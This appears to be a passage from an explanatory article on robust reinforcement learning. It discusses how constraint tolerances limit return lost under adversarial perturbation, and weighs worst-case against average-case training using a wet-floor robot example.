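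The tolerance also didn't reliably limit how much return a policy lost. The Walker2d policy had a tolerance of 10% but lost 33% under the worst attack, whereas the HalfCheetah policy had a tolerance of 50% and lost 4%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tolerance applies to discounted returns and the table to whole runs. But training can also violate the constraint, because it drops some terms from the theoretical limit and estimates others from samples. A stricter tolerance didn't reliably help either. With a related method on HalfCheetah, tightening it from 20% to 10% cut the return under one family of attacks from 4,680 to 888. The designer still has to tune η, though it is easier to interpret than λ.

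### The dispute over worst-case training

Critics object that worst-case training is too conservative and that the radius of its uncertainty set is arbitrary. Xu and Mannor warned in 2006 that it can produce a policy with mediocre results under every possible kernel, and that designers often choose the uncertainty set ad hoc. Rectangular sets make training more conservative by combining conditions that never occur together. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

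Defenders reply that a policy with a good average can still do very badly in the worst case. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a problem with two possible kernels in which the best policy for the nominal kernel does worse than the robust policy in the worst case, by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The largest possible return grows at the same rate, so the ordinary policy's worst case can be about as bad as an arbitrary policy's. The example proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that they are common. Wang and Atia also found large gaps in three test models. Ordinary planning led to worst-case long-run averages of −2, −1 and 0.1, compared with the best possible values of 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

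Part of the dispute is about the reward. If a fall on a wet floor breaks the robot and earns a reward of −100 instead of 0, Fast averages −1 at the estimated probability of 0.1, and an ordinary designer would choose Careful too. The average accounts for a disaster as long as the reward reflects how bad it is and its probability is known.

That probability is hard to estimate for rare disasters. If a broken robot scores −100, Fast beats Careful only when fewer than about 1.9% of floors are wet. If the true rate is 2%, the robot still has a 13% chance of meeting no wet floor in 100 runs. The defenders are therefore right that the weights in an average can be as arbitrary as a radius. But choosing the radius takes the same precision, since around an estimate of 1%, the robust choice switches from Fast to Careful at r = 0.009.

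Average performance is the better guide when failures are recoverable, there are many runs, and the frequency of failures is well known. For a company with a thousand parcel robots that can get up after a fall, the total repair bill depends on the average cost of a fall, and making every robot move very slowly would waste money. Worst-case protection is easier to justify when a single failure can't be undone, as in surgery, or when there is no record of how often bad conditions occur where the policy will be used. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that sees an unknown object on the road and should slow down or change lanes, whereas a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can reasonably carry on.

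The choice to train for robustness also depends on how much average performance it sacrifices. A robot with a memory gives up little speed to protect against wet floors, so even a designer who thinks they are unlikely has little reason to refuse the protection.
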